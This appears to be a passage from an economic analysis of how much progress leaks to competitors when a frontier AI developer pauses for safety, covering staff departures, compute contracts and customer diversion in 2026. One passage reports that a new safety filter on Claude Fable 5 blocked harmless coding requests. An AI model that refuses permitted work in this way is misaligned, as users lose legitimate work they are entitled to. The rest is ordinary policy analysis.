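DeepMind hired about 12 people per leaver in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has worsened a lot since then. But a laboratory can have many hires per leaver because it is hiring fast, as well as because its staff are loyal. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022. Combined with the hires per leaver, these growth rates imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of its start-of-year number of researchers over a year, and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years. For comparison,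 SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives a figure of about 9% for attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the rest may have joined other frontier developers, and some founded companies. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop.

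These figures can be applied to a hypothetical pause. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a stopped project, 20% would leave in a normal year, and the pause doubles that rate. After two months, about 33 more people have left than usual. If 60% of them join frontier competitors, the competitors gain 20 people, so input leakage is 2%. Leakage would be 8% if departures rose to five times the normal rate, or 12% if they only doubled but the pause lasted a year. Nobody knows how much a pause would raise departures, but it would have to raise them enormously to move most of the staff within months.

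A pause in hiring could matter more than resignations. At OpenAI's rate of 5.7 hires per leaver, the same developer would normally recruit about 190 people in two months. If it stopped hiring, many of them would stay where they were. Google and Meta are OpenAI's two largest sources of recruits, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, and both compete with it at the frontier. Input leakage doesn't include the people who stay, because they never worked for the slowing developer. But competitors would keep researchers they would otherwise have lost, and the leakage rate should include any extra progress that results.

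### Departures around the pauses of 2026

Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, too early to show any effect of that summer's pauses. No prominent researcher seems to have said publicly that they joined a competitor because of a pause. Coxon, whose resignation attracted the most attention, left because he thought development was too fast. If he stays out of frontier research, no competitor gains his labour and total progress falls slightly.

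Infobae cites a count of at least 14 senior people at OpenAI who left or reduced their roles during 2026, but the count includes people in sales and marketing and one who stepped back for health reasons. Such lists are a poor measure of how many researchers leave for other laboratories because of a pause, since some of these people would have left anyway.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before October 8: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that he believed the real reason was the safety concerns he had raised. OpenAI denied this. The dismissals could make it harder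 for OpenAI to attract safety staff who might otherwise like its slower pace, though they don't show whether researchers resign over a pause.

No large wave of departures was visible, which is weak evidence that short pauses cause few people to leave. OpenAI kept other research going, and Anthropic moved some staff to safety work in late 2026. Many employees of both companies also had a reason to stay, because they expected their shares to become easier to sell after a stock market listing. Waiting through a pause of a year or more would be much harder for them.

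### What a newcomer's labour is worth

A researcher who changes laboratories brings labour and knowledge of what their old laboratory tried and what worked. The labour alone would make little difference when few researchers move. If a competitor with 1,000 researchers hires 20 more, the extra labour would eventually lengthen the time horizon of its AI agents by about 0.6% in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which is equivalent to about two days of progress.

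This assumes that the newcomers are average researchers and share the compute the competitor already has. If the competitor also got 2% more compute, the gain would be about three times as large. A laboratory that turns down its researchers' requests for computing credits, as OpenAI reportedly did, may gain even less from another researcher with ideas to test.

Researchers who move may also work less well without their old colleagues. Research depends on trust and stable teams, as Axios points out, and frequent departures interrupt projects. Even well-funded new companies struggle to keep teams together. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. Sometimes part of a team moves together, which preserves more of its value. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures,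 went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

AI systems now do some of the research, and a developer keeps those systems when people leave. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". A competitor with similar systems has less need for another person to write code and run routine experiments. But someone with good judgement can direct many AI agents at once, so the best researchers may be worth more to a new employer than before. Hiring 20 of them could then gain a competitor much more than two days.

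### When a few people carry the methods

Even a few leavers could matter, mainly because of what they know. Suppose one of the 20 new hires knows a method that gets 30% more out of the same training compute. In the same model, this lengthens the time horizon by about 13%, a gain of roughly five weeks. That person's knowledge would then add far more than the labour of all 20. The gain is temporary, because the competitor might have found the method itself a year later, but it could decide which company is ahead until then.

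Nolan reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain strategically sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. When laboratories publish less, hiring their staff becomes a more important way to learn what they do. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that the company used internal Apple code names to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If that is true, a pause that leads many researchers to interview elsewhere could leak knowledge even if nearly all of them stay.

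Anthropic is the strongest historical example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Fortune (2025) reports that they did so because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. It has since become one of OpenAI's main competitors. The founders clearly contributed far more than the work they would have done at OpenAI, although Anthropic also needed many billions of dollars and a great deal of compute. A safety dispute can therefore create a new frontier developer even when the people who leave want the field to be more careful.

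Normal turnover already spreads knowledge, so only the additional spread counts as leakage. Suppose 20% of researchers leave in a normal year and 60% of those join a competitor, so that each researcher has a 12% chance of joining one, and a pause doubles that chance to 24%. If 50 people know a method, at least one will almost certainly take it to a competitor within a year, with or without a pause. If only five people know it, the pause raises the chance from 47% to 75%. This assumes that people decide independently, which OpenAI's staff did not do in 2023. Even so, it suggests that a slowing developer should worry most about the few people who know its most closely guarded methods. Paying five people enough to stay also costs much less than paying a thousand.

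## Chips and cloud capacity taken up by others

A developer that stops a training run still has its chips. It can leave them idle, use them to serve customers, give them to safety researchers, rent them to someone else or return them to the company that owns them. Only the last two options make the chips available to competitors, and most contracts don't allow the developer to return them.

Chips and cloud capacity seem unlikely to sit idle for long at present, because developers want more compute than they have. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan notes that Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Customers have usually wanted more compute than Anthropic could offer them.

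OpenAI has the same problem. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing subscribers who were using Astra. Cheaper plans and the API for software developers stayed open. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also confirmed pausing some training runs, but it evidently still had little capacity to spare for customers. Its largest run had restarted two weeks earlier, which probably explains part of the shortage, and other research may explain the rest. Chips set up for training may also be awkward to use for inference. Anthropic warns in its filing that it could be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change.

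Anthropic also kept its staff and computing capacity when it postponed its next pre-training run from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

### How developers divide their compute

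A pause in research affects only the compute that research was using, and that share changes quickly. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Free access to Claude accounted for up to another 7%, and the rest went to research and internal use. Estimates collected by Gan suggest that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures are all in dollars, not chips. The research shares also include some safety work, which took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

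Gan asks who should give up compute if a developer must do more safety research. In his 18-month scenario, the developer normally puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of the AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no milestone by more than 12 months.

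Whether the extra safety compute comes from customers or research depends on how many of the research chips can serve customers once the research is finished. If they all can, finishing early is valuable, so the regulator takes the compute from customers. With constant shares and Gan's main limit on lost services, safety's share of compute nearly triples to 14.8%, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and every capability arrives on time. If none of the freed chips can serve customers, delay matters less, so the regulator takes the compute from research instead. Research then falls to 40.7%, safety rises to 14.3%, and the last milestone arrives only about five weeks late.

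In both cases the laboratory keeps all its chips, so no compute leaks to competitors. Competitors could still win customers who get less service from the laboratory, but the model can't show this because it includes only one laboratory. The 12-month limit stands in for a rival, but it doesn't change in response to what the laboratory does.

Gan's results also depend on how compute is initially split between research and customers. If research starts with more than about 64%, getting safety compute by slowing research sacrifices less than cutting service, even if customers could use every chip freed from research. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in early 2026, which suggests that it should slow research before it cuts service. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

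### Who controls a chip when the work stops

A developer that owns its chips can leave them idle without breaking any contract, or rent them to a competitor within weeks. Most of Anthropic's capacity belongs to other companies, and the table shows its main contracts as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased racks) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | only after a default |
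| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | only after a breach, or for undelivered parts |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
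| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | most of it, if Lambda can't secure the site in time |
| AMD | more than $20 billion expected | first capacity in 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract |

Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's AI buildout at roughly $800 billion, including a further $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* takes its lower figure from an earlier confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO filing and says the company must pay about 80% of it whatever happens or however little capacity it uses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that the two totals aren't comparable because they mix minimums with potential spending. The public filing gives no total. OpenAI's Stargate project is similar in size at $500 billion, although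 Reuters says OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

When a developer stops using capacity it has committed to pay for, whether competitors can get it depends on the type of contract. A lease reserves particular machines, so competitors can't use them even if they are switched off. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes such a lease for Anthropic's Broadcom racks. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks serve as collateral, so if Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could presumably lease them to another firm. A minimum-spend contract, such as Anthropic's with Google, commits the developer to spending a sum of money, so Google may be able to sell any unused hours to someone else as well. Anthropic might have to go on using that compute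 to keep it from competitors.

About half of the total in Tom's Hardware's list is with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so any capacity Anthropic gave up there would go straight back to a competitor.

### Why weeks and years differ

Developers could once build frontier models on small amounts of rented compute, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A developer that stopped then could have returned its machines almost immediately. By the 2020s, a frontier developer needed tens of thousands of chips, which it had to order long before it could use them.

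Even a developer's most flexible rentals take 90 days' notice to end, so a developer that pauses for two months can't return them before it starts work again. It also has good reason to keep them, because someone else would probably take the capacity and the developer would then have to replace it with short-term compute, which costs more per unit.

A longer slowdown gives others much more capacity, but over time. A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and planned to double its capacity every year. It can return 10 units on 90 days' notice, and long contracts cover the rest. It has already ordered everything due in the next 15 months, the midpoint of Anthropic's 12-to-18-month purchasing lead time. It now gives notice on the 10 units and stops placing orders.

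| Months since the slowdown began | Compute it had planned to have | Compute it has | Available to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 6 | 141 | 131 | 10 (7%) |
| 15 | 238 | 228 | 10 (4%) |
| 27 | 476 | 228 | 248 (52%) |

For the first 15 months, the developer's own capacity more than doubles even though it has stopped ordering chips. By month 27, others can have 52% of the capacity it had planned to use. A developer that slowed only its research would still order chips to serve its customers. If two thirds of its planned growth was for research, others could have about 35% by month 27.

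The growth rate in this example is arbitrary, and a higher rate would make the late release larger. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

### Shortages of memory, chips and power

The share of released capacity that competitors take depends on the supply limits in the take-up formula. The tightest limit in 2026 is probably memory. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the working memory of most computers, rose by about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Memory makes up 40–50% of an AI chip's component cost. New factories will add little supply before 2027 or 2028, and the leaders of SK hynix, one of the three main suppliers, have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

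A lower price can't cut supply much in such a market, because the factories would run at full capacity anyway. If the elasticity of supply is only 0.1 and the elasticity of demand is 1, then when a developer with a quarter of the market cuts its orders slightly, other buyers take up 88% of what it gives up. If half of those buyers do no frontier research, frontier competitors get 44%. Gan cites short-run estimates of the elasticity of demand just above 1 for the text that language models process, although demand for chips may respond differently.

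Price isn't the only factor in who gets memory chips. When memory is short, a supplier may favour a developer it has invested in. Anthropic, for example, listed the three main memory suppliers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, among its investors when it announced its Series H funding round, and called them "strategic infrastructure partners". If a developer with such investors slows down, they could reserve memory for when it speeds up again or offer it to other customers. These relationships make it harder to predict which competitor would benefit.

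Power also limits take-up, because a competitor that buys a released chip needs a site with enough electricity to run it. Anthropic warns investors about delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, IBTimes UK reports. If a slowing developer cancels chip orders but keeps its powered sites, competitors may struggle to use the chips.

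A competitor with no spare power could still use new chips by replacing older ones. Matsuoka calculates that Nvidia's Rubin chips move about 2.2 times as much data to and from memory per watt as its H100s, which largely determines how fast they can answer customers. Swapping H100s for Rubins could therefore more than double a site's output. The net gain would be only about 55% of the new chips' output, because the competitor has to switch the old ones off. Training depends more on raw calculation, so the gain for research could be different.

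A competitor also needs software that works on the chips it gets. Anthropic runs its work on four families of chips and built its own system to distribute the work across them. A laboratory that has used only Nvidia's chips would gain less from Google's or Amazon's in the first few months.

A longer slowdown releases more capacity, but it also gives suppliers more time to adjust. By month 27 in the example, some new memory factories may have opened, and suppliers may be able to choose whether to build others. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, frontier competitors would take up about 30% of the 238 units of growth that the developer never ordered. That is 71 units, or 15% of the compute the developer had planned to have. If the shortage continued, they would get about 22% of that planned compute.

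### If demand weakens

A fall in demand for AI would sharply reduce this take-up. Suppliers would have more reason to cancel factories and data centres when a large buyer left, and competitors would have less use for its share. If the supply elasticity were 2 and the demand elasticity 0.3, all other buyers together would take up only 10% of the cut. Frontier competitors would gain 5% of the cut, which is less than 3% of the compute the example developer had planned to have at month 27.

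Matsuoka calculates that demand for tokens (the small units of text in which developers measure use) must roughly double every year for four years for new data centres to pay for themselves. He puts the probability of a crash at 25%, which is his judgement and not a result of the model. Borrowing has also become harder for some companies that supply AI developers. The extra interest that investors demand to lend to the computing providers CoreWeave and Oracle rose by 5.57 and 1.78 percentage points respectively in three months, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

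Existing chips would keep running through a slump. Matsuoka estimates that owners of old H100s can profit from running them at about a third of the price that a buyer of new chips would need to charge in 2026 to recover the full cost. Prices could therefore fall far enough to stop new orders while nearly all existing machines stayed in use. A developer that returned rented chips in a slump would make compute cheap for everyone else, but cancelling orders instead might give competitors almost nothing.

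### Capacity that has already changed hands

The largest known transfer between frontier developers began in May 2026. SpaceX, whose AI division develops Grok, agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Under the terms in SpaceX's registration statement (quoted in Willison, 2026), the capacity would build up during May and June, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. According to Matsuoka, the deal included all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips and about 300 megawatts of power. Further deals brought the potential total to $120.5 billion by October.

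A developer with money and suitable software can thus take over a very large data centre in about two months, much faster than it could order and install new chips. Anthropic announced the deal together with higher usage limits for Claude, so at least some of the capacity went to customers. That may have freed other chips for research, since Anthropic treats its compute as one pool.

SpaceX hadn't paused its own work, though. It was training Grok 5 at another site, Colossus II, and rented out capacity it could spare. Matsuoka reports that SpaceX has also signed leases with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI, and that Meta is setting up a business to rent out compute. A company with its own data centres could do the same if it paused. If it instead left a site like Colossus 1 idle for a year to keep the chips from competitors, it would give up $15 billion at Anthropic's original rate.

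The owner can also take the capacity back. Elon Musk has said publicly that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, according to the blog post *Anthropic's compute week*, by sensemaker. Even if that account is wrong, SpaceX can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. Anthropic might then have to slow down because a competitor wanted its chips back.

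Microsoft's retreat from some data-centre projects is closer to the slow form of leakage, in which a company gives up future capacity. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe with about two gigawatts of power, partly because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. They said that Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States. If they were right, capacity did pass to two frontier competitors. But the case doesn't show how much extra progress resulted, because Microsoft was still spending heavily on other data centres and OpenAI was looking for compute elsewhere.

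### When the spare compute goes to customers

A developer that moves compute from research to inference keeps its chips and uses them to sell more access to its models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. The next dollar would probably earn less, because the company would have to find new buyers, perhaps at lower prices. A pause in research could still raise profits for a while, and Világgazdaság makes a similar argument about Anthropic's delay.

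Most of that money would stay with the slowing developer and could pay for its research later. Some would go to the competitors that resell Claude, but less than the roughly 19 cents per dollar of revenue that Tom's Hardware's figures give for partner fees and marketing combined. Anthropic pays its suppliers much more than that in rent, but it would owe most of the rent with or without a pause, so it doesn't count as leakage. If the extra capacity attracts customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, that competitor loses revenue, so leakage through money could easily be negative.

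A developer that moves compute to inference could still help AI research elsewhere, because some customers use its models for that research. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, according to Hindustan Times, and some of that software presumably helps to build other AI systems. No developer publishes how much of its usage goes to such work. If a developer moved 20 units of compute to inference and frontier competitors bought 5% of it for their research, they would gain the use of one unit. That unit could be worth more to them than a unit of their own compute if the model was better than theirs, because it would replace skilled work as well as chips. However, the developer can refuse to sell to competing laboratories or keep its newest model to itself, while it can't control who rents the chips it has given back.

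## Customers and revenue that move to competitors

When a developer pauses training, its current model still works as well as before, so customers have little reason to leave until a competitor releases a better one. A developer that is four months ahead can pause for two months and still sell the best model. If it is only one month ahead, competitors overtake it during that pause and have the better product until it catches up.

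A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately, because customers who would have paid for it can buy a competitor's latest model instead. But many will keep using the developer's older model, in which case the developer loses only the extra money they would have spent. Withdrawing a model already on sale is more disruptive, because customers have to replace it before they can continue working.

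### Where lost sales go

The diversion ratio is the share of one seller's lost sales that goes to a given competitor. Competition authorities use it to judge how closely two merging companies compete. When there are no direct measurements, a common approximation assumes that departing customers choose among the other sellers in proportion to market share:

diversion ratio = share of lost sales that customers spend elsewhere × (competitor's market share ÷ combined market share of all other sellers)

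Suppose a developer has 40% of the market. Competitor A has 36%, competitor B has 12%, and companies that run freely available models for customers have the other 12%. The developer withholds a model and loses $100 million of sales a month. Customers drop projects worth $30 million and spend the other $70 million elsewhere. A gets $42 million of that, and B and the hosting companies get $14 million each. A therefore gains 42% of the lost sales, which is its diversion ratio, and the two frontier competitors, A and B, together gain 56%.

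Losing the $30 million that goes to no one leaves the slowing developer with less money for research and gives competitors no extra revenue, so total progress falls without any leakage.

These numbers are invented, and market shares can be a poor guide to where customers actually go. A developer that loses programmers as customers will probably lose most of them to the company with the next best coding tool, however small that company is.

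### How easily customers switch

Many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. In January 2026 about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Ramp provides company cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, so it can see which AI companies they pay. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the top 1% of its customers by AI spending per employee also buy from several suppliers. These businesses can move work to a competitor without opening a new account or, in most cases, getting another security approval. They remain customers of both companies, so the change would not show up in a count of customers.

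Routing services make switching easier still. Ramp launched one in August that sends each request to the cheapest model that meets the customer's standard, and to another model if a supplier fails (Ramp, 2026). Contracts don't seem to be a big obstacle either. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* calls them "not particularly restrictive", although this is based on what its economist heard from businesses that had signed or seen such deals.

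Switching is much harder when a company has built a model into its own product. Engineers have usually written instructions and tests around how one model behaves, and another model may fail in new ways. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In it, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the previous year. Among those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, while 13% needed almost none. Companies that never tried may need even more work to switch. A company that would need a month to switch has little reason to do so if the pause will last only two months.

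The time lost to a model change also varies a lot within one business. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, the software developer Justin Bartak (2026) reports that he lost one day when a government ban took away his model overnight, but a month when he chose to change versions himself.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks switching is easier than Marshall's survey suggests. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, he calls the cost of moving between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding agent "minimal". They can both be right, because a programmer can try another coding agent in an afternoon, but a bank needs longer to replace its customer service system. According to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so much of the revenue is probably easy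 to move. But customer service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and switching may become harder as companies build models into more of their products.

### From lost sales to lost research

If every developer puts the same fraction of each extra dollar of sales into research, research money moves in the same proportion as sales. In the example, frontier competitors' research budgets would grow by 56 cents for every dollar that the slowing developer's research budget lost.

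Revenue can move quickly when customers pay by use, because they can spend less from one day to the next. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from metered use, according to its stock market filing as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). A competitor that gains this revenue then has to wait for compute. If its purchasing lead time matched Anthropic's 12 to 18 months, revenue won in December 2026 would buy machines that start running between December 2027 and June 2028. It could rent capacity sooner if another company had some to spare, as SpaceX did in May.

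Lost revenue also takes time to affect the slowing developer, because most of its compute is already under contract. A short pause may end long before it changes anyone's research.

Outside investment can break this link between sales and research. Anthropic's reserves of about $132 billion were roughly eight times its revenue for the first half of 2026. A competitor with that much money doesn't need another company's customers to pay for its next data centre, and a shortage of chips or power may limit it more than money does. OpenAI could also absorb lost sales for some time. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, its money would last almost three years.

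But revenue can affect research well before the cash runs out, because investors watch it. OpenAI cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It was still struggling to complete the round in early December, and Forlini suggests slowing revenue growth could be one reason. If investors moved their money to a competitor instead, leakage through investment could be larger than through sales.

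Investors might also become more cautious about the whole industry. Shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12% the day after the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's weak revenue. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* argues that investors may question spending on AI infrastructure if OpenAI can't earn enough from its models. If they lent less to every developer as a result, competitors would slow down too and leakage would be negative.

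### When slowing down improves the accounts

Slower development can also improve a developer's finances. The developer can sell its spare research compute to customers and order fewer chips for future training, and investors may welcome the lower planned spending.

OpenAI made a similar choice for commercial reasons before its safety pauses. In the months before April 2026, it closed projects it regarded as distractions, including its video generator Sora, and concentrated on products such as coding tools. According to DT Next's *High-wire act*, insiders said the company wanted to be more disciplined as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But these were side projects, and a developer that delays its main model gives up much more future revenue.

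Anthropic's stock market listing suggests that a delay doesn't always deter investors. The company went public in November despite having postponed its next pre-training run, and on December 4 its shares were 45% above their initial price. Investors may have cared far more about its sales growth than about the delay. Still, a developer that can easily raise money while slowing down has less reason to fear losing some customers.

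### Which suppliers businesses chose in 2026

Ramp publishes the most useful regular figures on business customers. The table shows the share of businesses in its data that paid each developer in a given month. Ramp changed its method when it published the May figures, so the first two rows aren't comparable with the others.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January (old method) | 19.5% | 35.9% |
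| April (old method) | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). But the monthly changes that Ramp later reported imply that OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April under the new method.

Anthropic grew mostly without taking share from OpenAI. Between January and April, Anthropic gained 14.9 points while OpenAI lost 3.6. Even if every business in OpenAI's net loss went to Anthropic, that would explain only about a quarter of Anthropic's gain. As of January, each company was losing about 4% of its customers a month, and Ramp concluded that businesses were mainly adding Anthropic while keeping OpenAI.

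A third developer was also growing. In October 6.3% of businesses paid SpaceXAI, 2.2 points more than a month earlier.

Customer counts are a rough guide to revenue, because 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A few large technology companies could move a lot of money to a competitor without changing these customer percentages. Ramp's data also leave out consumers and most foreign companies.

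### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Economists can estimate diversion by watching what customers do when a product suddenly disappears. Something close to this happened after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful publicly available model, on June 9, 2026. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* reports that the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model three days later over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

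Anthropic kept gaining customers. It gained 1.4 points in June, while OpenAI lost 0.1, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Anthropic had gained 2.5 points in May, so the suspension may have slowed its growth by about a point. But its growth could have slowed anyway, and it gained only 0.25 points in September, when Fable 5 was on sale. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative, did not visibly gain customers from the suspension.

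This is weak evidence about a longer absence. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. Some businesses may have sent more work to OpenAI while still paying Anthropic, and others may have waited. Ramp's customers spent 42% more on tokens in July, which would fit delayed demand, but Freedom Bunker gives that figure for all suppliers together.

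Sales after the model's return are also hard to interpret because the product had changed. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a new safety filter blocked some harmless coding requests, and that the testing group BridgeMind reported much lower scores, which nobody had independently verified. Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) quotes an engineer at the company as saying the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows".

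That shortage of capacity probably reduced what the suspension cost Anthropic. If a developer has more demand than it can serve, chips that would have run the suspended model can run an older one for other customers, so it loses only the difference in price. A developer that already had idle chips would lose more revenue.

Customers also knew that the government had imposed the suspension. If Anthropic had chosen to withdraw the model, some might have worried that it would do so again and moved important work elsewhere. The June figures don't measure how customers would react to a voluntary withdrawal.

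### The ChatGPT uninstalls

Customers can also leave for political reasons. In early 2026 many people removed ChatGPT from their phones in protest at OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI had not slowed down or withdrawn a model, so we can't infer from the protest how customers respond to restraint.

Its lasting effect on revenue was probably small. Removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many users never paid. In April more than 900 million people still used ChatGPT regularly and OpenAI's annualized revenue (revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year) was $24 billion, according to DT Next. By late 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Growth this strong could hide many departures, but it makes a mass departure unlikely.

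The protest suggests that some people choose an AI company partly by its conduct. A developer that slows down for safety might win a few customers, which would lower leakage. Nobody has shown that it would win enough to make up for those it loses by having a weaker product.

### OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn 2026

OpenAI's results after September look like the strongest evidence that a developer loses customers when it holds back. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. In the same period, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October.

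In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion, an overestimate that makes the autumn look much worse than it was. BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had estimated OpenAI's August revenue at $40 billion with a method used for Anthropic. When OpenAI told them that its revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that growth to the $40 billion and got almost $70 billion. By OpenAI's own method, 70% growth to $50 billion implies a starting point of only about $29 billion.

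The two methods apparently treat sales through partners differently. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary very critical of OpenAI, attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue, meaning the full amount customers paid them. The $20 billion was therefore a difference in accounting, and OpenAI didn't lose customers worth that much. For the same reason, Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion.

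Revenue still stopped growing, and the Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI did release. Data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models, fit that explanation. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share of business spending there, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s. The peak came only weeks after OpenAI's August training pause. Google also gained share on OpenRouter after it released its Neon model in late November. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so these swings are probably much larger than those in the whole market.

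Falling prices affected all developers. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in about a month, according to Kharazian, so a developer whose prices fell that much would have to sell 27% more tokens to keep its revenue level. In October, Ramp's customers increased their token spending by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If shelving GPT-6.1 had sent many business customers to Anthropic, spending there should have grown by more than 0.5%.

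The decision could still have reduced OpenAI's revenue. Users liked GPT-6, and a good successor in October might have kept OpenAI's sales growing. If shelving the model caused OpenAI's entire revenue shortfall of about $12 billion against its target, and frontier competitors received 56% of this, as in the earlier example, they would gain $6.7 billion of annualized revenue. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's total in July. Even if that money raised one competitor's compute by 10%, the competitor would gain about two and a half weeks of progress under Whitfill and colleagues' model, most of it more than a year later. The true effect is probably much smaller, because poor reviews and lower prices explain at least part of the shortfall.

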